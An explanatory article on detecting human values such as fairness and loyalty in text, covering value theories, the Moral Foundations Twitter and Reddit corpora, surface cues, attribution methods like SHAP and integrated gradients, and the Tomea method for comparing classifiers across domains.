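# Explainable AI for checking whether language models learn context-specific expressions of human values

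## Human values in text, and what it would mean to learn one

In natural language processing, human value detection means identifying which values a tweet, forum comment or sentence from a news article expresses, such as fairness, loyalty or respect for authority. Social scientists use the results to follow the moral side of public disputes, such as those over vaccines or violent protest, in far more text than anyone could read. Trained models now do much of this work, but their answers come without reasons. The field of explainable AI tries to recover those reasons, for instance by scoring each word's effect on the model's decision.

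People express the same value in different words during a hurricane and during an election. A model may learn these differences, or it may label texts correctly by relying on names and topics that happen to accompany a value in its training data. Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023), in *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, point out that such models are likely to be used in sensitive areas like healthcare, and that a better overall score can hide critical mistakes, especially on texts that concern minority groups. Here, "learning a value" means only learning to recognise it in text, which is separate from whether a model acts on it.

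### Two theories of value

Most datasets take their labels from one of two psychological theories. The first is Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. Its proponents hold that moral judgement is mainly intuitive and that the intuitions fall into separate kinds, called foundations. The standard version, as given in the Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences, has five. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, which makes ten moral elements. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, wrote a guide for labelling texts with these elements, with a few anchor words for each.

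| Moral element | What the text expresses | Anchor words |
|---|---|---|
| Care | concern for looking after others | save, defend, protect, compassion |
| Harm | concern about people getting hurt | harm, war, kill, suffer |
| Fairness | support for fairness and equality | fair, equal, justice, honesty |
| Cheating | concern about cheating or exploitation | unfair, unequal, unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty | putting one's own group first | solidarity, nation, family, support |
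| Betrayal | concern about betraying or abandoning the group | betray, abandon, rebel (against the group) |
| Authority | respect for authority and tradition | duty, law, obligation, order |
| Subversion | concern about undermining them | rebel (against authority), chaos, disorder, betray (one's role) |
| Purity | keeping sacred things, such as the body, pure | sacred, preserve, pure, serenity |
| Degradation | concern about contaminating them | dirty, repulsive, disgusting, revolting |

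By definition, a vice label marks a prohibition, so a tweet labelled "harm" should object to hurting people. The guide is looser in practice. Its sample row gives the label "subversion" to a line whose speaker wants to be anarchy. The label therefore shows that subversion is at issue, but doesn't reliably show which side the writer is on. "Rebel" and "betray" also appear under two elements each, and only the target of the rebellion or betrayal distinguishes the two.

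Haidt later added liberty as a sixth moral foundation, and psychologists have since split fairness into equality and proportionality. Araque, Consoli and colleagues (2024) had to collect new labels for liberty in *A Novel Lexicon for the Moral Foundation of Liberty*.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values covers more than morality. Its refined version has 19 values, and *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) places them in order around a circle with four regions. Openness to change covers self-direction (of thought and action) and stimulation. Self-enhancement covers achievement and power (over people and resources). Conservation covers personal and societal security, tradition, and conformity to rules and to other people. Self-transcendence covers benevolence, which means being dependable and caring within one's own group, and universalism, which means concern for all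 people, care for nature and tolerance. Hedonism, face (keeping up one's public image) and humility are on the borders between regions.

The order matters because neighbouring values on the circle are compatible and values on opposite sides are in tension. A model that confuses personal with societal security therefore makes a smaller error than one that reads a wish for dominance as concern for all people. The ten moral elements have no comparable structure beyond their pairing. Yeste and Rosso treat the tension between opposing values as only a tendency, since a sentence can express both at once.

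### Dictionaries and classifiers

The older way to find values in text is to count words. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), the source of the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, compared liberal and conservative sermons by the frequency of words from a fixed list. *MoralStrength* (2019) expanded the dictionary to about three times as many lemmas (the base forms of words) and replaced yes-or-no membership with a graded weight. Another successor, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, gives each lemma a probability for each of the five foundations. Dictionaries are completely transparent, because anyone can look up why a text scored as it did. But they count "kill" the same way in a murder report and in praise for a comedian who killed it on stage.

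A value classifier is a model that assigns one or more values to a text. To make one, researchers collect texts, ask several people to mark the values in each, and merge the marks into one set of labels, usually by majority. Annotators often disagree. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) gives the example of a tweet that two annotators marked as harm and a third as care and fairness; a majority rule keeps only harm. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights until its output is close to the labels. Researchers usually start with an encoder such as BERT, a network that has already been trained on large amounts of general text and turns a sentence into a list of numbers. An added layer converts those numbers into one score per value, and the classifier assigns every value whose score passes a threshold. The classifier learns its own weighting of words instead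 of being given a word list. That weighting can change with the rest of the sentence, and researchers can't simply look it up.

A large language model can also serve as a value classifier if a researcher puts the definitions in its prompt. Yeste and Rosso compared this approach with a trained encoder on sentences labelled with Schwartz's values, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels found). The encoder, trained on 44,758 sentences, averaged 0.29 across the 19 values. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older open model that saw definitions but no training examples, reached 0.24. The gap is weak evidence about what newer language models can do. Both scores are low partly because the labels are sparse. About half the sentences express no value, and 0.24% of all sentences express humility.

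Hoover and colleagues compared dictionary word counts with a neural network that reads words in order, testing both on their tweets. In detecting whether a tweet is moral at all, the network had an F1 score of 0.80, while counts from two versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary gave 0.61 and 0.66. This setup helped the dictionaries, because a model trained on the labels learned how much weight to give each count. The gap was smaller for individual foundations. The network scored 0.70 for fairness, against 0.61 for the better dictionary, and 0.43 against 0.41 for loyalty.

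### The two main corpora

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which those tests used, has 35,108 tweets by its makers' count, though the Mformer paper notes that the released version has 34,987 unique ones. The tweets come from seven domains, which are the topics or events the texts were collected from. Thirteen trained undergraduates labelled the tweets, with three to eight annotators per tweet. A label stands if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it, so two votes out of four are enough.

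Moral tweets are rare even in heated debates, so Hoover and colleagues oversampled them. In each domain, they measured how close every tweet was in meaning to a set of seed words for each virtue and vice. They took the 500 closest tweets for each of the ten and added 500 with little moral loading. The label counts were still very uneven, as a selection from the figures of Liscio and colleagues shows.

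| Domain | Care | Fairness | Betrayal | Degradation | Nonmoral | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 456 | 515 | 40 | 122 | 1,744 | 11.5 |
| Baltimore protests | 171 | 133 | 621 | 28 | 3,826 | 51.3 |
| Black Lives Matter | 321 | 522 | 169 | 186 | 1,583 | 5.4 |
| Hate speech | 9 | 4 | 41 | 67 | 4,509 | 344.8 |
| 2016 US election | 398 | 560 | 128 | 138 | 2,501 | 9.6 |
| #MeToo | 206 | 391 | 366 | 941 | 1,565 | 4.0 |
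| Hurricane Sandy | 992 | 179 | 146 | 91 | 1,313 | 6.4 |

The last column is the mean imbalance ratio, which is the count of the domain's most common label divided by the count of each label, averaged over all eleven labels. A perfectly balanced domain would have a ratio of 1. The hate-speech domain has only four examples of fairness, too few for a classifier to learn anything about fairness, so whatever it does with that label in that domain must come from something other than those examples.

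Trager and colleagues built the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus in 2022 because earlier corpora of this kind had come only from Twitter. It has 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) groups these subreddits under US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. At least three trained annotators labeled each comment using eight categories, including a separate one for proportionality, so scores on this corpus are not directly comparable with scores on the Twitter corpus.

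### Three senses of context

Researchers agree that moral language depends on context, but they use the word for at least three things.

Context can mean the rest of the sentence. Hoover and colleagues give the example "I am going to MURDER THAT DOG, it is just TOO CUTE", in which the verb suggests harm but the sentence as a whole does not.

Context can mean the surrounding document. A post that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible" clearly expresses a moral judgment, but which moral foundation it reflects depends on what the writer has in mind. It is probably cheating if the writer is a secular liberal worried about women's rights, and perhaps degradation if the writer is a conservative Christian. Earlier posts in the thread would often make this clear, but a classifier that receives only the one post lacks that information.

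Context can also mean the domain, which is how Liscio and colleagues use the word. Freddie Gray was a Black man whose death in police custody set off the Baltimore protests. Hoover and colleagues expect his name to have a very different moral relevance in Black Lives Matter tweets than in All Lives Matter tweets, even if the surrounding words are the same.

### Why a high score is not enough

A surface cue is a word or pattern that often appears with a value label in the training data without expressing the value. In the Twitter corpus, "Sandy" may be one. The corpus's creators collected the hurricane tweets using the hashtags #HurricaneSandy and #Sandy, and about 22% of those tweets have the care label, compared with 3% of the Baltimore tweets. A classifier trained on all seven domains together can predict care more accurately by raising its care score whenever "Sandy" appears, even though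 the storm's name does not express care.

Ordinary testing will not show whether a classifier has learned to recognise betrayal or only a word that often appears with it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a collection has 1,000 tweets, 200 of them labelled betrayal, and that a certain street name occurs in 180 of those and in 20 of the others. A rule that labels every tweet containing the street name as betrayal is right in 180 of 200 predictions and finds 180 of the 200 cases, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. If the researchers set aside a random fifth of the tweets for testing, the street name will be about as common there, and the rule will again score about 0.9. A classifier that recognises betrayal but makes a few mistakes could get the same score. The test measures agreement with the labels on texts like the training texts, so it cannot distinguish two rules that agree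 on those texts, even if they would differ on others.

Yeste and Rosso keep all sentences of a document in the same data split, so a classifier cannot benefit from having seen the rest of the article, but even careful splitting does not remove cues that run through the whole collection. Selection by seed words probably makes this problem worse in the Twitter corpus, because it favours tweets that use familiar moral vocabulary. Tweets that express loyalty in unusual ways were less likely to be included, although they might have revealed that a classifier relies only on that vocabulary.

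Dictionaries built from data can have the same problem. One method Araque and colleagues use assumes that a word expresses whichever side of a moral foundation is more frequent in the documents where it occurs. This is often true, but the same assumption can cause a street name to be classified as a moral term.

### Four predictions

The claim that a model has learned a value is too vague to test directly, but it implies at least four things that an experiment could show to be false.

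1. The model recognises the value in new words. Someone who thinks an event unfair may write "It's so unfair!" or "They had NO RIGHT to do that", to take two examples from the annotators' guide. A model that has learned about cheating should catch the second even if its training texts mostly used words like the first.
2. It changes its answer when a familiar word changes meaning. The dog is the simple case. A harder one is "rebel", which should point to betrayal when the rebellion is against one's own group and to subversion when it is against the government.
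3. It weights domain-specific expressions as people in that domain would. The standard is awkward to apply, because the labels come from outsiders: of the corpus's 13 annotators, all students at one Californian university, ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal, which is not an obvious panel for All Lives Matter.
4. Its internal representation of the value affects its output. If some pattern of activity inside the network stands for fairness, then strengthening or weakening that pattern should move the fairness score and leave loyalty mostly alone. Otherwise the pattern may be a by-product that the model computes and never uses.

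A model can pass one of these and fail another. For example, a dictionary that listed every synonym of "unfair" would do well on the first and badly on the second.

The third prediction raises a difficulty that runs through the whole subject. Suppose a classifier trained on the Baltimore tweets gives "Freddie Gray" a large weight for cheating. People tweeting about the protests may have used the name to say that the police had done wrong, in which case the weight is correct. Or the name may just have appeared in tweets that annotators labelled as cheating because of other words, in which case the weight is an accident of the sample. The weight would look the same either way, and finding that it is useless in another domain does little to settle the question, since a real local expression would also fail to transfer. Hoover and colleagues treat such local meanings as normal, and advise anyone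 with a new domain to label some of its tweets and train on those as well.

Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the weight itself, such as how readers familiar with the protests interpret the name without the rest of the tweet, or how the classifier labels an otherwise morally neutral sentence that contains the name. Some cases may have no clear answer, because a hashtag can start as only a topic marker and become a moral statement as people use it, and a corpus collected over those weeks will contain both uses.

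## How a decision is attributed to words and context

Researchers can't look up how much weight a neural value classifier gives to "Freddie Gray", so they estimate it, usually by hiding parts of the text and recording how the output changes. The result is an attribution, a score for each part of the input based on how much it contributed to the model's decision.

Attribution is difficult because a word's effect depends on the words around it. "Defiance" probably raises a subversion score more next to "police" than next to "cancer", so it has no single effect to measure. Each attribution method has its own rule for dividing credit for the score among the words.

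### Shapley values

The best-known rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. For a value classifier, the players are the words of a text and the winnings are the classifier's output for one label. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

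Here $N$ is the set of words in the text, and $d$ is the number of words. $S$ is any group of those words without word $i$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is its size. The value function $v(S)$ is the output, such as the probability of "subversion", when the classifier receives only the words in $S$. The square bracket is the change in output when word $i$ is added to the group. The exclamation marks are factorials (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the words in which the words in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. The Shapley value is the average change in output when word $i$ is added, if the classifier receives the words one by one in random order.

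In an invented example, a classifier gives "subversion" a probability of 0.05 when a researcher masks both "defiance" and "police" in a tweet, 0.30 when only "defiance" is visible, 0.10 when only "police" is visible and 0.75 when both are. The researcher can unmask the two words in only two orders.

| Order | Change credited to "defiance" | Change credited to "police" |
|---|---|---|
| "defiance", then "police" | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 |
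| "police", then "defiance" | 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The scores sum to 0.70, the full rise in the output from 0.05 to 0.75. Shapley values always sum to the total change in the output. They also give equal scores to words that play the same role and zero to a word that never changes the output. They are linear, so the scores for the sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline Shapley's proof that no other formula has all four properties. The proof doesn't establish whether an explanation of a classifier should have exactly these properties.

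### What a list of word scores hides

On its own, "defiance" raises the probability by 0.25 and "police" raises it by 0.05. Together they raise it by 0.70, which is 0.40 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra 0.40 is an interaction, which occurs only when both words are present. The Shapley formula splits it equally, adding 0.20 to each word's own effect. "Police" therefore scores 0.25, and four fifths of that comes from its combination with "defiance", which a reader can't tell from the score alone.

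A second classifier could have the same outputs for no words and both words, but give 0.50 for "defiance" alone and 0.30 for "police" alone. Its Shapley values would also be 0.45 and 0.25, even though the two words do not interact. On a tweet that praises a patient's defiance of cancer, the first classifier would give subversion a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.50, if no other word mattered. An explanation should reveal that difference, but the word scores are identical for both classifiers.

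Interaction scores separate the joint effect of words from their individual effects. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends Shapley's formula from single words to groups. For groups of up to two words, it gives 0.25 to "defiance", 0.05 to "police" and 0.40 to the pair in the original example. Interaction scores can also be negative. In the tweet about murdering a dog because it is too cute, a good classifier of harm should have a positive score for "MURDER" and a negative one for the pair "MURDER" and "CUTE", because the second word cancels the effect of the first. The pair's score is direct evidence about context, meaning here the rest of the sentence.

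The number of scores grows quickly, though. A 30-word tweet has 435 word pairs and 4,060 triples, too many to read. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Classifiers usually add up evidence as log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) and convert the total to a probability at the end. If the two words in the example only added their separate effects in log-odds, the probability with both would be about 0.475, which would appear as an interaction of 0.125 on the probability scale. So about a third of the 0.40 could come from the conversion alone. Researchers who report interactions should therefore name the scale, and log-odds are usually the better choice.

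### Estimating the values with SHAP

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the classifier's output for every subset of the words. A 30-word tweet has more than a billion subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods that estimate Shapley values for a model's inputs.

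The simplest estimate comes from revealing the words in several random orders and averaging the resulting changes. Halving the typical error requires four times as many orders.

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method for models of any type, replaces this with a linear regression. It masks many random sets of words, records the output each time, and fits a formula that starts from a base value and adds a fixed amount for each visible word. The fitted amounts are the scores. What makes them estimates of Shapley values is the weight of each masked text in the fit. For a text with $k$ of its $d$ words visible, the weight is

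$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

where $\binom{d}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ words from $d$. In a 30-word tweet, a version with a single visible word has a weight of 1/30, and so does a version with a single hidden word. A version with 15 visible words has a weight below one billionth. This makes some sense, since nearly empty texts show a word's effect on its own and nearly complete texts show its effect in full company. The empty and the complete text have infinite weight, which in practice means that the fit must match them exactly.

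Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it includes all subsets. In the two-word example, the separate effects of 0.25 and 0.05 fall 0.40 short of the required total of 0.70, and the best fit splits the shortfall evenly, which again gives 0.45 and 0.25. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders to reach similar accuracy. Its results are still estimates, and with few samples, two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same tweet can rank its words differently.

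### What it means to hide a word

To measure a word's effect on a classifier, a researcher can delete the word, replace it with BERT's mask symbol, or insert words from other texts. Each option can itself affect the output, so the scores depend on the choice. If the comparison text in the example keeps "police" and changes only "defiance", the output rises from 0.10 to 0.75, and the whole 0.65 increase is attributed to "defiance". "Police" gets zero because it is the same in both texts. Sarpong and Commey point out that such results don't contradict each other, since they measure effects relative to different comparison texts.

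Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the classifier's average output over texts that contain the visible words. That average is hard to compute, so their practical methods assume that words occur independently and replace the hidden words with text that may not fit. This assumption is plainly false for language, so the methods run the classifier on strings unlike anything in its training data, where its output may be erratic.

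Filling the gaps only with words that fit avoids the strange strings, but it can give credit to words the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier ignores "Freddie Gray" and reacts only to "murdered", and the two often occur together in the Baltimore tweets. When only the name is visible, many of the fitting completions contain "murdered", so the average cheating score is already high and the name receives part of the credit. With independent replacement it would receive none. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree about which approach is better in general. For finding surface cues, independent replacement seems the safer choice despite its odd sentences, because the researcher wants to know whether the classifier uses the name. Completions that fit show how much the name helps a reader guess the prediction.

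In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) use the language model to generate the replacements, so they don't have to choose a mask. They average the probability of the model's response over every token (a word or piece of a word) that could stand in the position, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to this average. If the response "subversion" has a probability of 0.75 with "defiance" in place and 0.15 on average over the replacements (again invented numbers), the score is log 5, or about 1.6.

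This removes an arbitrary choice but has the same weakness as completions that fit. In a stock phrase, the other words may make the original token almost certain. The average then consists mostly of the original text, so the score is near zero however much the model relies on the token.

### Integrated gradients

Masking requires only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. This works for text because the network represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding, which can be changed by small amounts.

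A gradient computed at the full input text can badly understate how much a word influenced the decision. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at $x=1$. Similarly, when a confident classifier's output is close to its maximum, the gradient can be small for every word, including the words that led to the decision.

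Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up the gradients along the way from an empty input to the real one. Their method, integrated gradients, gives the $i$th number in the input the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In this formula, $F$ is the model's output for one label, $x$ is the input, and $x'$ is the baseline, an input that represents the absence of content. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point in the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The fraction is the slope of the output in the direction of $x_i$, and the integral averages this slope along the line. A word's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

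These scores also add up, in this case to $F(x)-F(x')$. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference. They advise checking this for each text, which is one of the few checks in the field that take little computation. The number of steps doesn't depend directly on the length of the text, so the method suits long inputs.

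The recommended baseline for text is an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no word, because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. The points between this baseline and the actual input don't correspond to text either, so the method relies on how the model behaves on inputs it would never receive in real use.

Attributions can reveal when a model relies on surface cues. In one application, a network learned to recognise what type of answer a question calls for. Most of the words with high attribution scores made sense, such as "how many" for questions with numeric answers. But the network also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, as in one about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than another player.

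Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and rise proportionally to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it remains the smaller one throughout. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs rise. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions.

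### Leave-one-out, LIME and attention

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn from the complete text and records the drop in output. It requires one model run per word plus one for the original text. In the running example, "defiance" scores 0.65 and "police" 0.45. Their total of 1.10 exceeds the actual rise of 0.70 because each score includes the whole interaction between the two words.

Redundant words cause the opposite error, in which each word gets too little credit. Suppose a tweet contains "unfair" and "unjust", and either word alone is enough to raise the cheating score from 0.05 to 0.90. Removing only one leaves the score at 0.90, so this method assigns both words zero importance, while their Shapley values are 0.425 each. This matters for moral language because angry people often repeat a point in different words.

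LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes random sets of words, runs the model on each version, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to versions closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. LIME resembles Kernel SHAP, and both need more computation as the number of versions grows. But Ribeiro and colleagues chose the measure of closeness by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee show that with those choices the scores don't generally equal Shapley values and may not add up to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME can miss a word that matters if the output doesn't change across the versions near the text.

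Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because a transformer such as BERT computes them anyway. They determine how much each token's representation draws on every other token, but a heat map of them can look like an explanation without being a reliable one. Shilpika and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Jain and Wallace that attention weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. Information also reaches the output by routes other than attention.

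When a value classifier scores all ten moral elements at once, its encoder produces one set of attention weights for the whole text, so the heat map for care is the same as the heat map for betrayal. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against a label.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. A study that reports one method's scores without the mask or baseline it used leaves out part of the result.

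### Sentences, earlier posts and supplied documents

Any part of the input can be a player in Shapley's game, and single words are often the wrong unit when the context is the surrounding document. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the post that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible", along with earlier posts, one of which contains thirty words about women's rights. Removing any one of those words changes little, because the other twenty-nine still make the topic clear, so word-by-word removal would make the earlier post seem unimportant. Removing the whole earlier post might sharply lower the probability of "cheating", which would show that the model had used it to interpret "reprehensible".

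Attributing a model's answer to parts of its prompt is called context attribution. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) defines it through leave-one-out, which keeps the model's original answer fixed, removes one unit of the prompt and computes how probable the answer still is. Done directly, this takes one run of the model per unit, so long prompts require a lot of computation. ContextCite, an earlier method described in the paper, removes several units at a time and fits a simple model to the results, much as LIME does.

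Liaw and colleagues reduce the computation needed by making deletion gradual. A weight between 0 and 1 controls how far the model's attention ignores a unit, and a weight of 1 removes it. Their algorithm measures how the answer's probability begins to change as each weight rises from 0. To capture the curvature, it also raises many weights at once in random combinations, then extrapolates to full removal. For a given accuracy, the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of units. This guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that joint effects shrink quickly as they become more complicated.

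They tested this on a small scale, giving a language model with about a billion parameters twelve short documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. Removing that document had the largest effect, but they had measured its effect directly beforehand and used the algorithm only for the other eleven. They also say that with twelve units, it may be faster to remove each one than to use the algorithm. The mathematics is sound under its assumption, but the method has not yet been shown to be useful for large models and real threads.

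Units can also be too large. A sentence often contains several pieces of information, and its score doesn't show which one the model used. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace each token of an answer to single tokens in the supplied text. They build a simple stand-in that predicts the next token by a vote among the most similar passages in the context, because exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently for such votes. They report 11 to 23% higher accuracy than earlier methods.

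However, the scores describe the stand-in, and a context token can have a positive score only if it matches the token in the answer. This makes sense for tracing a copied date or name, but it makes the scores nearly useless for a value label, because people who write about betrayal rarely use the word "betrayal". If the prompt contained a definition of betrayal, the positive score would go to the definition.

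Leave-one-out on larger units has no such restriction. It also allows a test specific to prompted value classifiers, in which a researcher removes the definition of subversion from the prompt and checks whether the labels change. If they don't, the model was probably relying on a notion of subversion it learned in training, and writing the definition carefully made little difference.

None of these methods can attribute a decision to context in the sense of the domain. They can attribute it only to what is in the input, which doesn't include the hurricane or protest that shaped the training data. Evidence about domains has to come from comparing many texts or several trained models.

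### From one prediction to a whole dataset

The explanations described so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A claim that a classifier has learned to recognise betrayal concerns its general behaviour, so it needs a global explanation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that local scores can be combined into global explanations. Tomea, a method for comparing value classifiers across domains, sums each word's scores over a dataset to make a moral lexicon.

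Summing a word's contributions across tweets can hide how its effect depends on context. Suppose "rebel" adds 0.30 to the betrayal score in each of a hundred tweets about turning on one's own group, and subtracts 0.30 in each of a hundred tweets about opposing a government. The classifier distinguishes the two meanings, as it should, but the sum is zero, the same as for a word it ignores, such as "the". Summing absolute values prevents the cancellation but doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score.

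Word frequency also distorts summed scores. A word that contributes 0.02 in each of 1,000 tweets totals 20, while "treason", which contributes 0.50 in each of 20 tweets, totals only 10. Averaging puts "treason" first, but it also means that a word that occurs once can top the list by chance. It is better to keep the individual scores, look at their spread for each word, and read some of the tweets where the word scores highest and lowest.

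Sarpong and Commey also describe SAGE, which measures a feature's importance across a whole dataset directly, without first explaining individual predictions. It applies Shapley's formula to the model's average error on the dataset, so it credits a feature for making predictions more accurate, not merely for changing them. It doesn't expose surface cues, though, because these also improve accuracy on the dataset.

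### When values overlap

Even an explanation that divides credit among words perfectly can mislead about which value those words express. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that values depend on one another, so an explanation may attribute a decision to the wrong value. Their position paper reports no experiments and concerns AI systems that consider values when making decisions, but the same error can easily occur with text classifiers.

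Suppose annotators gave many tweets about police violence both the harm and the cheating label. A classifier trained on them may learn to raise its cheating score for tweets containing "beat". The word's Shapley value for cheating will then be high, which accurately describes how the classifier behaves. It doesn't show that the classifier detects unfairness, because the classifier is detecting violence, which was often labelled as cheating too. If a model must choose a single label, its probabilities sum to one, so a word that raises the probability of authority must lower that of at least one other label. A word may therefore get a negative score for subversion only because it raises the score for authority.

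Linearity offers a partial remedy. The Shapley values for the difference between two outputs equal the differences between each output's Shapley values, so a researcher can see which words favour one label over another. If "rebel" scores 0.40 for betrayal and 0.35 for subversion, it barely separates them. If "comrades" in the same tweet scores 0.30 and 0.02, it contributes much more to the difference, which is reassuring because it names the target of the rebellion. But the comparison depends on how the tweets were labelled. If annotators gave most such tweets both labels, the classifier had little chance to learn the difference.

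## Comparing the words a classifier relies on across domains

Liscio and colleagues developed Tomea, a method for comparing what classifiers learn from different domains. For each domain, Tomea uses SHAP scores to list the words that push a classifier towards each moral element, then measures how much two domains' lists differ. This is a new use of SHAP scores, which are computed in the standard way.

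### From tweets to moral lexicons

Liscio and colleagues trained seven BERT classifiers, one for each domain of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. They trained each classifier first on the other six domains and then on 90% of the tweets from its own, keeping the remaining 10% for testing. They chose this order because earlier work had found that it transfers well, and because a researcher with a new dataset can usually start from older labelled ones. As a result, all seven classifiers have seen nearly the whole corpus and differ mainly in which domain came last.

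Tomea then makes ten moral lexicons from each classifier, one per moral element. Each lexicon is a list of weighted words, which Tomea produces in three steps.

1. SHAP scores every word in every tweet of the classifier's own domain, once for each moral element.
2. A lemmatiser replaces words with their base forms where it can, so that "protests" and "protest" count as one word.
3. Tomea adds up all the scores for each base form. The sum is the word's impact.

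Seven domains and ten elements give 70 lexicons. The nonmoral label gets none.

The paper describes the first step as trying every combination of the words in a tweet. That is infeasible for longer tweets, and generating all the lexicons took only 70 hours of processor time, or about seven seconds per tweet, so the software must have estimated the scores. Liscio and colleagues give the version of the SHAP library they used but not what it substituted for the hidden words, which can change the results.

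Before comparing two lexicons, Tomea converts each impact to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the lexicon's average. The z-scores in the paper reach 27.7, which would be practically impossible if impacts followed a bell curve. Scores this high can occur if thousands of words have almost no impact and a handful have a very large one.

The conversion is necessary because raw impacts depend on the size of the dataset and how often the classifier predicts the element. But it also makes weak lexicons harder to detect. If a classifier has learned almost nothing about fairness, its fairness impacts will be small and mostly noise, and dividing them by their small standard deviation makes them look as large as those of a classifier that has learned fairness well.

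### The two distances

Tomea compares two lexicons for the same moral element with what Liscio and colleagues call the m-distance. For domains $A$ and $B$, it is

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left(z^A_w-z^B_w\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words that occur in both domains, and $z^A_w$ and $z^B_w$ are the z-scores of word $w$ in domains A and B. The square root is the Euclidean distance between the two domains' z-scores. If three shared words have z-scores of 5, 1 and 0 in one domain and 2, 1 and 4 in the other, the differences are 3, 0 and −4. The Euclidean distance is then 5, and dividing it by the number of shared words gives an m-distance of 5/3, or about 1.67.

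Words that occur in only one domain, such as an expression unique to one protest, don't affect the distance. Researchers can still read them in the lexicons.

The d-distance between two domains is a single number, the square root of the sum of their ten squared m-distances. The table shows the calculation for All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter. The distances in the table and below are the published values, which Liscio and colleagues multiplied by 100 for readability.

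| Moral element | m-distance | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.62 | 2.62 |
| Harm | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| Fairness | 1.49 | 2.22 |
| Cheating | 1.30 | 1.69 |
| Loyalty | 1.54 | 2.37 |
| Betrayal | 1.34 | 1.80 |
| Authority | 1.80 | 3.24 |
| Subversion | 1.85 | 3.42 |
| Purity | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Degradation | 1.30 | 1.69 |

The squares sum to about 21.59, and the square root of that is 4.65, which differs from the published d-distance of 4.64 because of rounding. Authority and subversion together contribute 31% of the sum, which is why Liscio and colleagues looked more closely at subversion.

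Across the 21 pairs of domains, the d-distance ranges from 4.62 to 6.84. All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter are relatively close, as Liscio and colleagues expected. Other results are less intuitive. The closest pair is the 2016 election and Hurricane Sandy, at 4.62. The Baltimore protests are further from Black Lives Matter (6.23) than from Hurricane Sandy (5.56), although the protests and Black Lives Matter both concern police violence against Black people.

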